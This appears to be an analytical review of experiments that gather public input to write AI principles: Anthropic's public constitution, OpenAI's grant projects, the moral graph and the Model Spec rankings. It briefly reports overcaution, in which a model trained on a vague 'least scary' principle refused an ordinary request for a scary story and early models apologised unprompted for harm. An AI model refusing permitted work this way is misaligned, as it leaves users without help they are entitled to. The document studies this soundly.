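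Three people then merged similar statements, first separately and then by consensus, which left 75 principles. Three statements about racism and sexism became one principle, while twelve about honesty and accuracy became eight. Each comparison of two responses in training normally uses one principle drawn at random from the list, so an idea spread over eight principles has more influence than an idea in one. Keeping the duplicates would have given more weight to ideas that many people submitted. In a blog post about the experiment, Huang and colleagues say that this might have represented majority opinion better, and that they aren't sure they made the right choice.

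Finally, the team reworded each statement as an instruction for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They considered a standard template that would have kept the public's wording ("choose the response that's most consistent with statement X"), but were wary of departing from a style they knew worked.

A small rewording of a vague statement can have surprising effects. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on the company's constitution wrote one. The participant who proposed the rule may have been thinking of horror stories, or of a chatbot that threatens people. The process did not allow a follow-up question, which would have settled what the participant meant.

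Collecting people's reasons could help with this. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that builds a constitution from people's reasons for preferring one response to another and from their general statements about AI. People preferred this constitution, both for themselves and for widespread use, to one that an earlier method inferred from preferences. So the method of turning public input into principles can affect which constitution people prefer.

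### How the two constitutions differ

The researchers judged that the public and company constitutions share roughly 50% of their concepts. The public one emphasizes impartiality and accessibility more, and more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

| Subject | Public constitution (75 principles) | Company constitution (58 principles) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | Give information that reflects all sides | No close match |
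| Disability | Be understanding, accessible and flexible | No close match |
| Medical advice | No close match | Avoid giving an impression of medical authority |
| Non-Western audiences | No close match | Four principles on avoiding offence or harm |
| The AI's own goals, power and risk to humanity | A handful of principles | About 15 principles |

The last row may reflect what each group knew. Anthropic's staff think about power-seeking AI as part of their job, whereas participants received only short instructions and an optional FAQ. A briefing on the subject might have led participants to write more principles about it, or to decide that honesty and politeness mattered more.

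The public constitution also doesn't cover questions that divided people. It includes neither "prioritize the interests of the collective" nor "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty". In the earlier example, 62% of a panel want a chatbot to decline to give its opinion on abortion. If support were the same in both groups, that statement would score only 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38, and the company would have to settle the matter itself.

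This makes the process more likely to produce a similar constitution if it is repeated. In the kidney experiments, people almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs, and a second panel would surely also want a chatbot to be truthful. But most developers would have chosen truthfulness without consulting the public.

### Training and testing two models

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, a small model of the time. The team kept everything else the same, including the other training data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

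Using the same prompts for both models was "likely a mistake", according to the team's blog post. Training can teach a principle only if some prompts make it relevant. If no prompt involves a disabled user, for example, the principle about disability will rarely help decide between two responses. Prompts written for the public constitution might have made the models differ more.

The researchers also had to decide how much weight to give harmlessness compared with helpfulness. Early versions of both models replied to "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight. This weighting affected how the models behaved, but the public had no say in it.

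| Test | Public model | Company model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into points. A lead of 22 points means that raters would prefer the company model about 53% of the time. The paper calls this difference only just statistically significant, while the earlier blog post reports no significant difference. (The paper also labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.)

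The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with especially large reductions for disability and physical appearance. It was 2 to 3 points less representative of every political group on a test that compares models' answers with those of American survey respondents. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality.

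### What similar scores can and cannot show

CIP called the experiment a success, citing the public model's lower bias and otherwise equivalent performance. The scores show that principles from the public can produce a working model, but not that the two constitutions are interchangeable, because most of the tests, such as arithmetic, hardly depend on a model's values. None of the tests directly measured how a model talks about its own goals or power, although this is one of the largest differences between the constitutions.

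After reading both constitutions, two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, and the models did respond differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the company model replied that it had no view on controversial claims. When asked whether to ban dogfights to the death, the public model answered yes and the company model declined to advise. Because the prompts were designed to find differences, these examples show that differences exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

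The scores are even less informative about stability, since there was only one public constitution. If a second panel had dropped the principle about disability and added one about patriotism, a model trained on its constitution could still have scored 72% on general knowledge. To test stability across panels, Anthropic would have had to recruit a second sample, repeat every step and compare the resulting rules and models.

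Some checks would take much less work because the votes are public. Researchers could split the participants into two random halves and see whether both halves rank the same statements highest. They could ask a different team to merge the statements, or try several cut-offs. Huang and colleagues suggest such sensitivity analyses as future work. They didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, so it's hard to know how much any change to the principles would matter.

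### Wording and whether models follow it

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined both the wording of principles and whether trained models follow them. They collected 185 principles from several sources, including the public statements with the most and least support in Anthropic's experiment. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, then used each principle to choose between the two responses in pairs that people had already compared. Its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

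Positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", matched human choices more often than negative ones, with odds 1.27 times as high. If a negative principle matched 55% of the time, a positive one would match about 61% of the time. But the researchers mostly compared different principles, not two wordings of the same principle. Principles about reliability may match people's choices better than principles about avoiding medical advice, regardless of wording. It is therefore unclear whether the public constitution benefits from being mostly positive, though the result looks favorable.

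The pattern was different after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on the company's 58 principles and used another copy of Llama to compare its responses with those of the original model. The trained model won 63% of comparisons judged by a principle against aggression, but only 26% of those judged by a principle about friendliness. Its average win rate across all 58 principles was 45.5%, so training on the constitution had made its responses slightly worse by the constitution's own standards.

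If this result holds more widely, a public that asks for a friendly chatbot may not get one, even if every earlier step goes well. But the training conversations all came from a dataset about avoiding harm, so the model had many chances to learn not to be aggressive and few to learn to be friendly. The choice of dataset may explain the result better than the wording does, and it resembles the problem with Anthropic's shared prompts. The study also used a much smaller model than today's leading ones and a simpler training method than Anthropic's, and it did not train on the public constitution.

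There is good evidence that some benchmarks are insensitive to a model's principles. A model trained on only 15 of the 58 principles scored 66.3% on general knowledge, compared with 66.0% for the model trained on all 58 and 65.8% for the model without this training. The two trained models differed clearly on resistance to "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The model with 15 principles scored 0.68 and the one with all 58 scored 0.58.

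### Is voting on Polis deliberation?

Anthropic described the exercise as an online deliberation process. Participants on Polis could read each other's statements, which might have made them think, but they couldn't reply to a statement or ask its author for a reason. They also voted as they went along rather than after hearing the arguments. Huang and colleagues say that letting participants deliberate could yield "a more reflective public voice".

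Polis's developers deliberately left out replies. Small and colleagues argue that this makes it harder for individuals to drag a conversation off topic. Colin Megill, another of the platform's founders, points out that most people on social media read without writing, but almost anyone can click "agree". The design also helps stability because, without small groups or facilitators, a persuasive speaker can't sway a whole room. The votes are therefore closer to 1,000 independent opinions than those of a citizens' assembly would be.

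The drawback is that nobody had to consider how the principles fit together. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) argues that Polis treats consensus as a pattern for a computer to find, not something people reach by talking. A Dutch civic leader told Connor that his association stopped using Polis after one trial because it had reported consensus among statements with "no substantive connections" between them. The public constitution has a similar weakness. Under its principles, a model should be "most open and honest" and go along with questions "without filter", but also be the least harmful. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model, whereas participants in a discussion would probably have noticed the tension and said which principle should come first.

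Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, participants never voted on the finished text. Most had voted on only a fraction of the statements, and the researchers merged statements afterwards. A final vote on the 75 principles would have been simple to add and might have shown whether people recognised the result as theirs. That recognition depends partly on the method. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by another method's summary than by Polis's.

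### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic has used at least one result of this experiment in its products. In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights. This was a sensible principle to adopt because another panel might well have raised the subject too. Participants submitted at least three statements about disability, although none of the organisers' starting statements mentioned it.

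Anthropic's January 2026 constitution is harder to connect to the public's votes. When Anthropic announced it, the company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and did not mention a public vote. The document may retain ideas from 2023, but it explains values in long prose passages, so readers can't match its contents to public statements as they could with a numbered list. The 2023 participants also gave no reasons that Anthropic could have used in those explanations.

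Others have continued with the method. CIP's *Community Models* offers any group a tool for writing a constitution for an open-source model, again using Polis and the group-aware consensus score. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries building their own AI models should draft, test, criticise and revise a public constitution in repeated rounds. Repetition would show how the results change over time, but only if the organisers kept the selection method and some of the questions the same. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether different results came from a change in public opinion or in the procedure.

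## OpenAI's public input experiments, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI started by paying outside teams to try different ways of gathering public views, whereas Anthropic trained a model on one set of public votes. OpenAI announced its programme in May 2023 and awarded $100,000 grants to ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. The projects included video discussions with an AI facilitator, a collection of test cases modelled on case law, and consultations run by the Philippine news site Rappler (OpenAI, 2023).

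### Did opinion really change from day to day?

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". It concludes that developers should collect public input thoroughly enough to capture values that rarely change, and often enough to detect changes in views.

OpenAI gives no figures for this finding, and three of the teams describe experiments that could not have measured it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* describes changes within a single session, in which participants answered a question before and after an activity. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) interviewed each participant once. For *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues held two rounds of voting, but with different people in each.

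The finding is plausible, since people in the kidney studies often changed their answers within days. But when a team recruits new people each day, its totals can also change by chance, even if nobody has changed their mind. A team could check for this by surveying two panels on the same day. If those panels differed as much as panels surveyed on different days, the day-to-day differences would not be evidence that opinion had changed.

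### Optimists online

OpenAI also reports that the people some teams recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of AI models' behavior. The Collective Dialogues team measured both patterns in its work on medical advice, using a 2023 Pew survey for comparison.

| View of AI | Americans in Pew's survey | Participants | Support for the medical rules within this group |
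|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 10% | 31% | 87% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 36% | 43% | 78% |
| More concerned than excited | 52% | 26% | 54% |

Overall, 75% of participants supported the rules. If the panel had had the same mix of views as Pew's respondents, the figure would have been

$$\frac{0.10 \times 87 + 0.36 \times 78 + 0.52 \times 54}{0.98} \approx 66\%$$

The team similarly estimates that true support could be up to 10 points lower than it measured. Both estimates assume that Pew's figures were still accurate and that attitudes to AI were the only difference that mattered. A second panel from the same recruitment site would probably have repeated the error.

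### How Collective Dialogues produced rules

The Collective Dialogues team wanted rules that people in every large social group would support. It ran its process three times in the United States, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 people.

A run began with 250 to 300 people reading about the issue on Remesh, a platform for large text discussions. They answered open questions in their own words and voted on one another's answers. Nobody could read hundreds of answers, so a statistical model used each person's votes to predict whether they would agree with the rest. The team then scored every answer by its support in the least favourable group:

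$$b_i = \min(a_{i1}, a_{i2}, \ldots, a_{iN})$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees with answer $i$, and the groups include men, women, age bands, religions, races and political parties. If 70% of Democrats, 64% of independents and 58% of Republicans agree that a chatbot should decline to give its opinion on abortion, and every other group agrees at a higher rate than Republicans, the score is 0.58. More support among Democrats would not raise the score. This score uses demographic groups, whereas the Polis score in Anthropic's experiment uses groups of people who voted similarly on the statements.

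GPT-4 turned the highest-scoring answers into 30 to 40 possible rules. It also rated from 0 to 1 how strongly an answer supported each rule, and the team multiplied this rating by the answer's score. In one example, a rule about linking to reputable sources received 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The organisers then picked 7 to 15 rules by hand and asked experts to improve them. For instance, when doctors pointed out that "trusted sources" was vague, the team added a ranking of medical evidence that puts medical societies' guidelines first and doctors' opinions last. Another 250 to 300 members of the public commented on the revised rules, and a final panel of 1,000 voted.

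| Rules on | Overall | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 85% | 79% | 77% |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 87% | 76% | 72% |

OpenAI reports that support was over 72% in every party, but the team's table shows a low of exactly 72%. Each final panel had about 270 Republicans, so the margin of error on the Republican figures is around 5 percentage points. Even so, at least two-thirds of Republican participants supported the vaccine rules, which is impressive given how divided Americans are about vaccines.

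### Would another run produce the same rules?

High support for the finished rules doesn't show that a second run would have produced the same ones, because people might have supported many other sets of sensible rules just as strongly. The early steps left many other outcomes possible. In a vaccine dialogue with 273 people, the team's list of results includes eleven consecutive answers with estimated agreement of 55%. Two of these conflict, since one would have the AI rely heavily on bodies such as the World Health Organization and the other would have it avoid the subject and leave it to professionals.

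Small groups add to the uncertainty. Only 82 people in that dialogue were in the youngest age band, so the margin of error on their agreement is about 11 points before counting errors in the predicted votes. Because the score depends entirely on the least favourable group, chance variation in one small group can move an answer far up or down the ranking. The team lists the organisers' many decisions, including which rules to keep and which experts to ask, as a limitation of the process.

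Two of the rules were put to more than one panel in similar form. All three sets open with a statement that the rules are incomplete or need regular updating, which received 74% support in the medical set, 88% in the vaccine set and 92% in the set on war. The ranking of medical evidence appears in two sets and received 64% in one and 73% in the other. With panels of 1,000, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Support for much the same idea can therefore move by 18 points when its wording and setting change (the medical version called the rules a "dynamic framework", which may have put people off). Because the wording and subject varied between the sets, the gaps don't show that the panels themselves disagreed.

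According to OpenAI, every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. They lost every vote, and a developer who looked only at the overall percentages would miss this minority.

The voting method can also matter. Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned 183 people, recruited from the Global South and from people with disabilities, to different systems for voting on how an AI image generator should handle stereotypes. Some used a ranked vote, and others used quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same option uses more voting credits than the last, so people who strongly favor one option have fewer credits left for the others. In the first round, with 102 people, the method affected how participants divided their votes (p = 0.022), and the option of using additional information about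 the user received about 11 points less under quadratic voting. The option of learning from each user's preferences had the largest average share in that round under all four combinations of voting method and voting power, although Sharma and colleagues write that different systems produced different winners.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues doubt that a developer should count opinions at all. They argue that a slogan such as "abortion is murder" hides what a person cares about, and that taking a majority or an average discards what people have learned from experience. They instead ask people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice.

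The team recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond, often asking about a difficult decision in their own life.

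The chatbot summarised each interview in a "values card", a short list of things the person attends to because they matter in themselves. If someone were choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, the card would include whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but not whether it is open. A word such as "honesty" can produce several different cards, because one person might attend to how strong the evidence is and another to whether they are speaking from the heart.

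To combine the cards, the researchers asked which values were wiser. They counted value A as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with something else. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, such as a parent who stops trying to instil discipline and tries to spark curiosity instead. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

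The researchers rank the values with PageRank, a method that Google's founders devised for web pages. In its usual form, leaving aside an adjustment for values that no arrow leaves, the score of value $v$ is

$$PR(v)=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{u\to v}\frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

where $N$ is the number of values, the sum covers every value $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows leaving $u$, and $d$ is usually 0.85. Suppose participants judge "give her the facts" wiser than "tell her what her faith teaches", and "help her decide for herself" wiser than "give her the facts". The scores are then about 0.09 for the facts, 0.05 for the faith and 0.13 for deciding for herself. The facts and deciding for herself have one arrow each, but deciding for herself scores higher because its arrow comes from a value that has already beaten another.

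The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. Two other groups of 300 people rated exercises on Polis, and their ratings were lower. The value most often expressed by women who had considered or had an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' votes, it rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. They take the rise as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing the experts. The result also depends on the counting rule, as it did with the Habermas Machine.

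### Is the moral graph robust?

Klingefjord and colleagues call a training target robust if a well-resourced outsider would find it hard to influence. They argue that values cards meet this standard because a speech or a campaign can change the slogans people repeat without changing the choices they have made in the past. As evidence, they had a language model rate how ideological each person's first message was, and compared the rating with whether the person later said their values expressed what they cared about. People whose first messages were ideological were just as satisfied as everyone else.

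That is a good sign that the interviews did not alienate people with strong views. But nobody in the experiment tried to influence the graph, so the results don't show how hard that would be. To test this, the researchers could have shown some participants a campaign video before the interview and compared their cards with the other participants'.

One interview, which the researchers published in full, gives a reason for doubt. The participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder, and the chatbot later offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users to follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians".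 The card left out her condition, and despite the chatbot's assurance, the graph is meant to guide a model that talks to everyone. The chatbot changed the record of her values within a few minutes, even though the values themselves might be hard to change.

The stories are another weak point, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. A reader who agrees that the parent became wiser by giving up discipline for curiosity might also have agreed with an equally sympathetic story in which a parent gave up curiosity for discipline. If many people accept both stories, the arrows partly reflect which ones GPT-4 happened to write. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They found only one small loop in the graph, where following the arrows leads back to the starting value, but there would also be few loops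 if GPT-4 consistently wrote stories in one direction.

The arrows are also based on few votes. Five hundred people reading three stories each gives 1,500 answers, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If 60% of the public would agree that a change of values was wise, a group of 15 would still lack a majority in favor about 21% of the time. If 80% would agree, that happens less than 1% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants overwhelmingly agreed on the direction of the arrows, in which case a second panel would reproduce most of them. But losing one arrow can greatly change a value's rank. In the example above, if the arrow to "help her decide for herself" disappeared, that value would fall from first place to joint last.

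### Public aims and expert rules

Some members of the Collective Dialogues team later tried to separate what people want from their guesses about how to achieve it. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone without medical training who wants a chatbot to help a user survive a medical crisis. She may prefer a response that would do harm, and her vote would then misrepresent her aim. The researchers therefore asked the public only about aims and left the rules to experts.

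The researchers tested this on three kinds of conversation about mental health, from general questions to emergencies. About 300 Americans discussed what the chatbot should achieve and avoid. GPT-4 drafted aims from the answers that had broad support, and seven mental health experts revised the drafts. About 300 more people then voted on the revised aims, and the researchers kept each one that had over 75% support overall and over 66% in every group.

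Between 96% and 98% of participants supported the resulting sets of aims, compared with 76% for a set of mental health rules made with the earlier process. The researchers suggest that people agree more easily on aims than on policies. This is probably right, and it should also make the aims more stable, since a second panel is very unlikely to reject a set that 96% of the first supported.

The experts then wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hinder each aim. A rule's weight $w_r$ is the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hinder, averaged over all the aims. A language model grades how well a response follows each rule, with a score $s_r$ from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the response's overall score is

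$$\frac{\sum_r w_r s_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

If a response follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5. A developer could use these scores to train a model or to block bad responses. On 65 test responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.84 with mental health experts' own ratings.

However, the weights averaged only 0.35, and the lowest was 0.13. Evidently, experts often thought a rule would make no difference to an aim, or disagreed about whether it would help. Seven other experts might have written quite different rules, but Konya and colleagues didn't test this. If experts from the same small group also rated the 65 responses, the high correlation partly reflects their consistency with their own earlier judgments.

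Dividing the work this way suits questions where people share an aim but lack knowledge, such as how to respond to someone who is suicidal. It would help less with the abortion question. Nearly everyone might agree that a chatbot should "support the user's wellbeing" and "respect human life", but the experts would then have to decide what respecting human life requires. That isn't a technical question, so a much smaller group would be left to settle the public's disagreement.

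### Ranking responses for the Model Spec

After the grants, OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team to build its own process. In an April 2024 talk, Teddy Lee of OpenAI said the team was incorporating some of the grant prototypes and wanted to hear from people who don't use OpenAI's products as well as those who do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI said the pilots had informed some of its edits to the spec but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

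The larger exercise followed in August 2025. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. GPT-4o had written one of the four, and OpenAI had generated the other three to represent different opinions about the best answer. OpenAI didn't ask participants to read the Model Spec.

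To compare the public's preferences with the Spec, OpenAI gave a reasoning model the text of the Spec and had it rank the same responses. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

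### What 80% agreement means

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the 80%. It probably took pairs of responses and counted how often the participant and the model preferred the same one. Four responses make six pairs, so the participant and model would typically agree on about five, compared with three by chance.

Inconsistent answers alone could explain the other 20%, so it doesn't show that people object to the Spec. As with the kidney choices, inconsistency limits how well any model can match people. If people depart from their usual preference in one comparison out of five, even a model that always picks that preference would agree with them only 80% of the time. They would then repeat their own choices 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), the same rate as in the ten-person study of AI responses. OpenAI could have settled the matter by asking some participants to rank the same responses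 twice.

The figure also depends on which prompts OpenAI selected. Suppose participants agree with the model on 90% of comparisons about honesty and 60% of those about politics. With the same opinions, overall agreement would be 80% if the set had two honesty prompts for every political one, and 70% if the ratio were reversed.

The results could also depend on which model interprets the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledges. It gives the example of a sentence under which models should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". One model might take this to mean that it should write a persuasive essay against abortion when a user asks for one, while another might take it to mean that it should describe the arguments fairly. The two models would rank the same responses differently, so the public would seem to agree with the Spec more under one model than under the other.

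OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with participants because it had already learned what people tend to like. Running the model again without the Spec would show how much it contributed to the agreement. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence that the public supports the Spec.

### From disagreements to edits

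OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed edits. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's written explanations supported the changes. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

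The automated method had two versions, one that examined large batches of conversations and one that examined a single conversation at a time. Their proposals overlapped substantially, which is modest evidence that translating public input into rules gives stable results. But both versions relied on the same ranking model, so its errors would have affected both. Edits chosen because they improve agreement with a particular group can also fit quirks of that group. OpenAI could check for this by developing the edits with half the participants and testing them on the other half.

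OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. Some clarified ambiguous wording where participants already agreed with what the Spec intended. Others would have changed a principle, and OpenAI says it is less likely to accept such changes to its highest-level rules. It adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, whether a model could reliably identify a user's intent, and what product changes were already under way.

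These concerns are reasonable, but participants were in no position to weigh them. Someone ranking four replies to a request for erotica is not thinking about children's safety or users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, and someone who likes one tailored political message has no reason to imagine a million of them. People can consider such risks when briefings or discussion raise them, but OpenAI's participants worked alone and never heard one another's reasons. The exercise was therefore closer to a detailed survey than to a deliberation, and OpenAI's staff did the weighing that members of a citizens' assembly would have done themselves.

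Participants did not vote on the final proposed edits, and OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Two years earlier, the OpenAI-funded Collective Dialogues team had 1,000 people vote on its finished rules. Each run cost about $10,000, including the earlier stages. OpenAI could have afforded a similar vote on the edits, which would have caught at least the worst misreadings.

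OpenAI published the participants' data, so other researchers can repeat much of the later work, for example with a different model applying the Spec, but they can't learn from the data what people would have said about other prompts.

### What OpenAI has reported since

In March 2026, OpenAI said that it was still investing in collective alignment and had made many changes to the Spec because of public feedback, including input from its efforts to consult the public democratically. It gave no new figures on public input and didn't say which changes came from the 2025 rankings and which from ordinary complaints and feedback forms. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit, and staff from various departments approve the final text.

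OpenAI also wants to be able to revise the Spec "without turning [it] into an unstable moving target". Public input could make that harder if each new panel led to different edits. Internal review has limited this risk so far, because a change in public preferences alters the Spec only if OpenAI's staff agree with it. For the same reason, a Spec that stays the same from year to year is not evidence that the public's views have stayed the same.

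## Can deliberated values serve as training targets?

OpenAI's staff can keep the Model Spec steady by turning down a panel's suggestions. A company that wants to follow its panel can't do that, and the earlier cases suggest that the panel's 62% could have been 52% or 48% with other participants, another briefing or another facilitator. How much this matters depends on what the company claims. An opposite result from a second panel would undermine the claim that the company found out what the public would want on reflection, but the narrower claim that it asked people fairly might survive.

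### A judgment with a date on it

Fishkin and colleagues defend deliberative polls by arguing that an informed recommendation is useful even if people later drift back to their earlier views. By the same reasoning, a training target only needs to reflect views that were well informed when people gave them. *Living constitutions* assumes that no version of an AI constitution will be perfect and proposes repeated rounds of revision. Commitments based on human rights would stay more or less fixed, while working rules would remain open to change.

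Nelson (2026), in *What Do We Want From AI?*, gives a reason to hope that some judgments will last anyway. People's views of a new technology can change quickly as they learn about it, but the "public values" behind them change slowly. In a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, over 90% supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy. Nelson expects deliberation to connect new questions to such values, and thinks the resulting positions are less likely to change quickly. The follow-up to America in One Room makes this doubtful for specific policies, since most of the overall shift in opinion had disappeared within ten months.

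A panel's judgment at one point in time is a reasonable basis for a rule, provided the rule is dated too. The company could publish the rule with the month the panel met and the briefing it received, and commit to holding a new panel a year later.

But this defence covers only changes over time. If another 200 people with equally good information would have voted the other way on the same weekend, the company can't say that informed people in June wanted its chatbot to decline, only that these 200 did.

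### One panel's answer for millions of users

If another facilitator would have led the deliberation to the opposite rule, the rule looks arbitrary, and a model trained on it applies it to everyone. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) examines a similar complaint about hiring and lending software. Creel and Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. They think this manager does not usually wrong the other candidates, because candidates have no general right to a sensible hiring rule.

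The situation changes when many employers use the same software. Creel and Hellman note that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used one firm's automated candidate screener. Someone whom the software misjudges may then lose access to a large part of the job market. Creel and Hellman argue that the wrong is this systematic exclusion, and that the arbitrariness matters because an arbitrary rule can't justify such a large harm.

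The argument applies only partly to chatbots. A user who gets a balanced summary instead of an opinion on abortion has lost little and can ask another chatbot, but a user who can't get medical information has lost more. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) makes a related point about coercion. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily buy it elsewhere, any more than a vegan supermarket does, but it might if everyone had to shop through that assistant.

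A consultation shared by a whole industry carries more risk than one company's panel. Six companies took part in the 2025 forum on AI agents. If they all adopted its results as rules, a chance outcome of that weekend would affect the users of all six, who couldn't avoid it by switching from one to another.

Creel and Hellman settle on defining an arbitrary decision as one that fails to serve the decision-maker's own aims. Someone could argue that a panel's 52 to 48 verdict isn't arbitrary in this sense, because the panel has reasons for it and the company gets the rule it wanted, one backed by thoughtful people. This is a good argument if either rule would be acceptable, but a poor one if the result changed because a facilitator nodded at the right moments, as at Yale, or because a summary repeated a number that someone had typed in passing.

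The alternatives to deliberation are not obviously more stable. *Position* (2026) argues that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget. A rule written by a company's own staff might also have been different if another team had written it, and companies don't publish what a second team would have written.

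### The comparison with elections

Several writers think that AI principles can gain authority from the way they are chosen, much as the winner of a close election takes office even if rain could have changed the result. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different beliefs, rather than try to identify the true moral principles for AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) expects such principles to come from "a fair process of social deliberation". According to the Ash Center's *Mini-Public Selection* (2023), the random choice of members itself gives a mini-public legitimacy.

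Steingrüber and Baum explain the appeal of this view. Reasonable people disagree deeply about right and wrong, so a developer can't justify a rule by proving it correct. If everyone affected has a say, the developer can offer a political justification instead. But the procedure also rests on moral assumptions, such as the idea that votes should count equally, and some of the people affected might reasonably reject those assumptions too.

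Company panels lack much of what gives elections their authority. Almost every adult can vote in an election, the result is binding, and the losers know when they will get another chance. A panel's 200 members speak for millions of people who have never heard of it, and the company both sets the question and decides whether to follow the answer. A panel that disbands after a weekend can't organise against a company that ignores it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) traces the authority of law to broad support for the institutions that make it, and no AI company's consultation yet has such support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers should pay less attention to lotteries and deliberation and more to enduring democratic publics.

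Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people accept decisions they dislike, using 181 online workers and proposals such as a higher federal minimum wage. Some participants first gave a 45-minute interview to an AI. Some used a display that showed where other people stood and played recordings of their experiences. Everyone faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate and trusted the process more.

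That gives some hope that the losing 38% would accept a panel's verdict. However, a good display could also lead people to accept a result that the organisers had steered. These participants also had little to lose, because the online experiment couldn't change the federal minimum wage.

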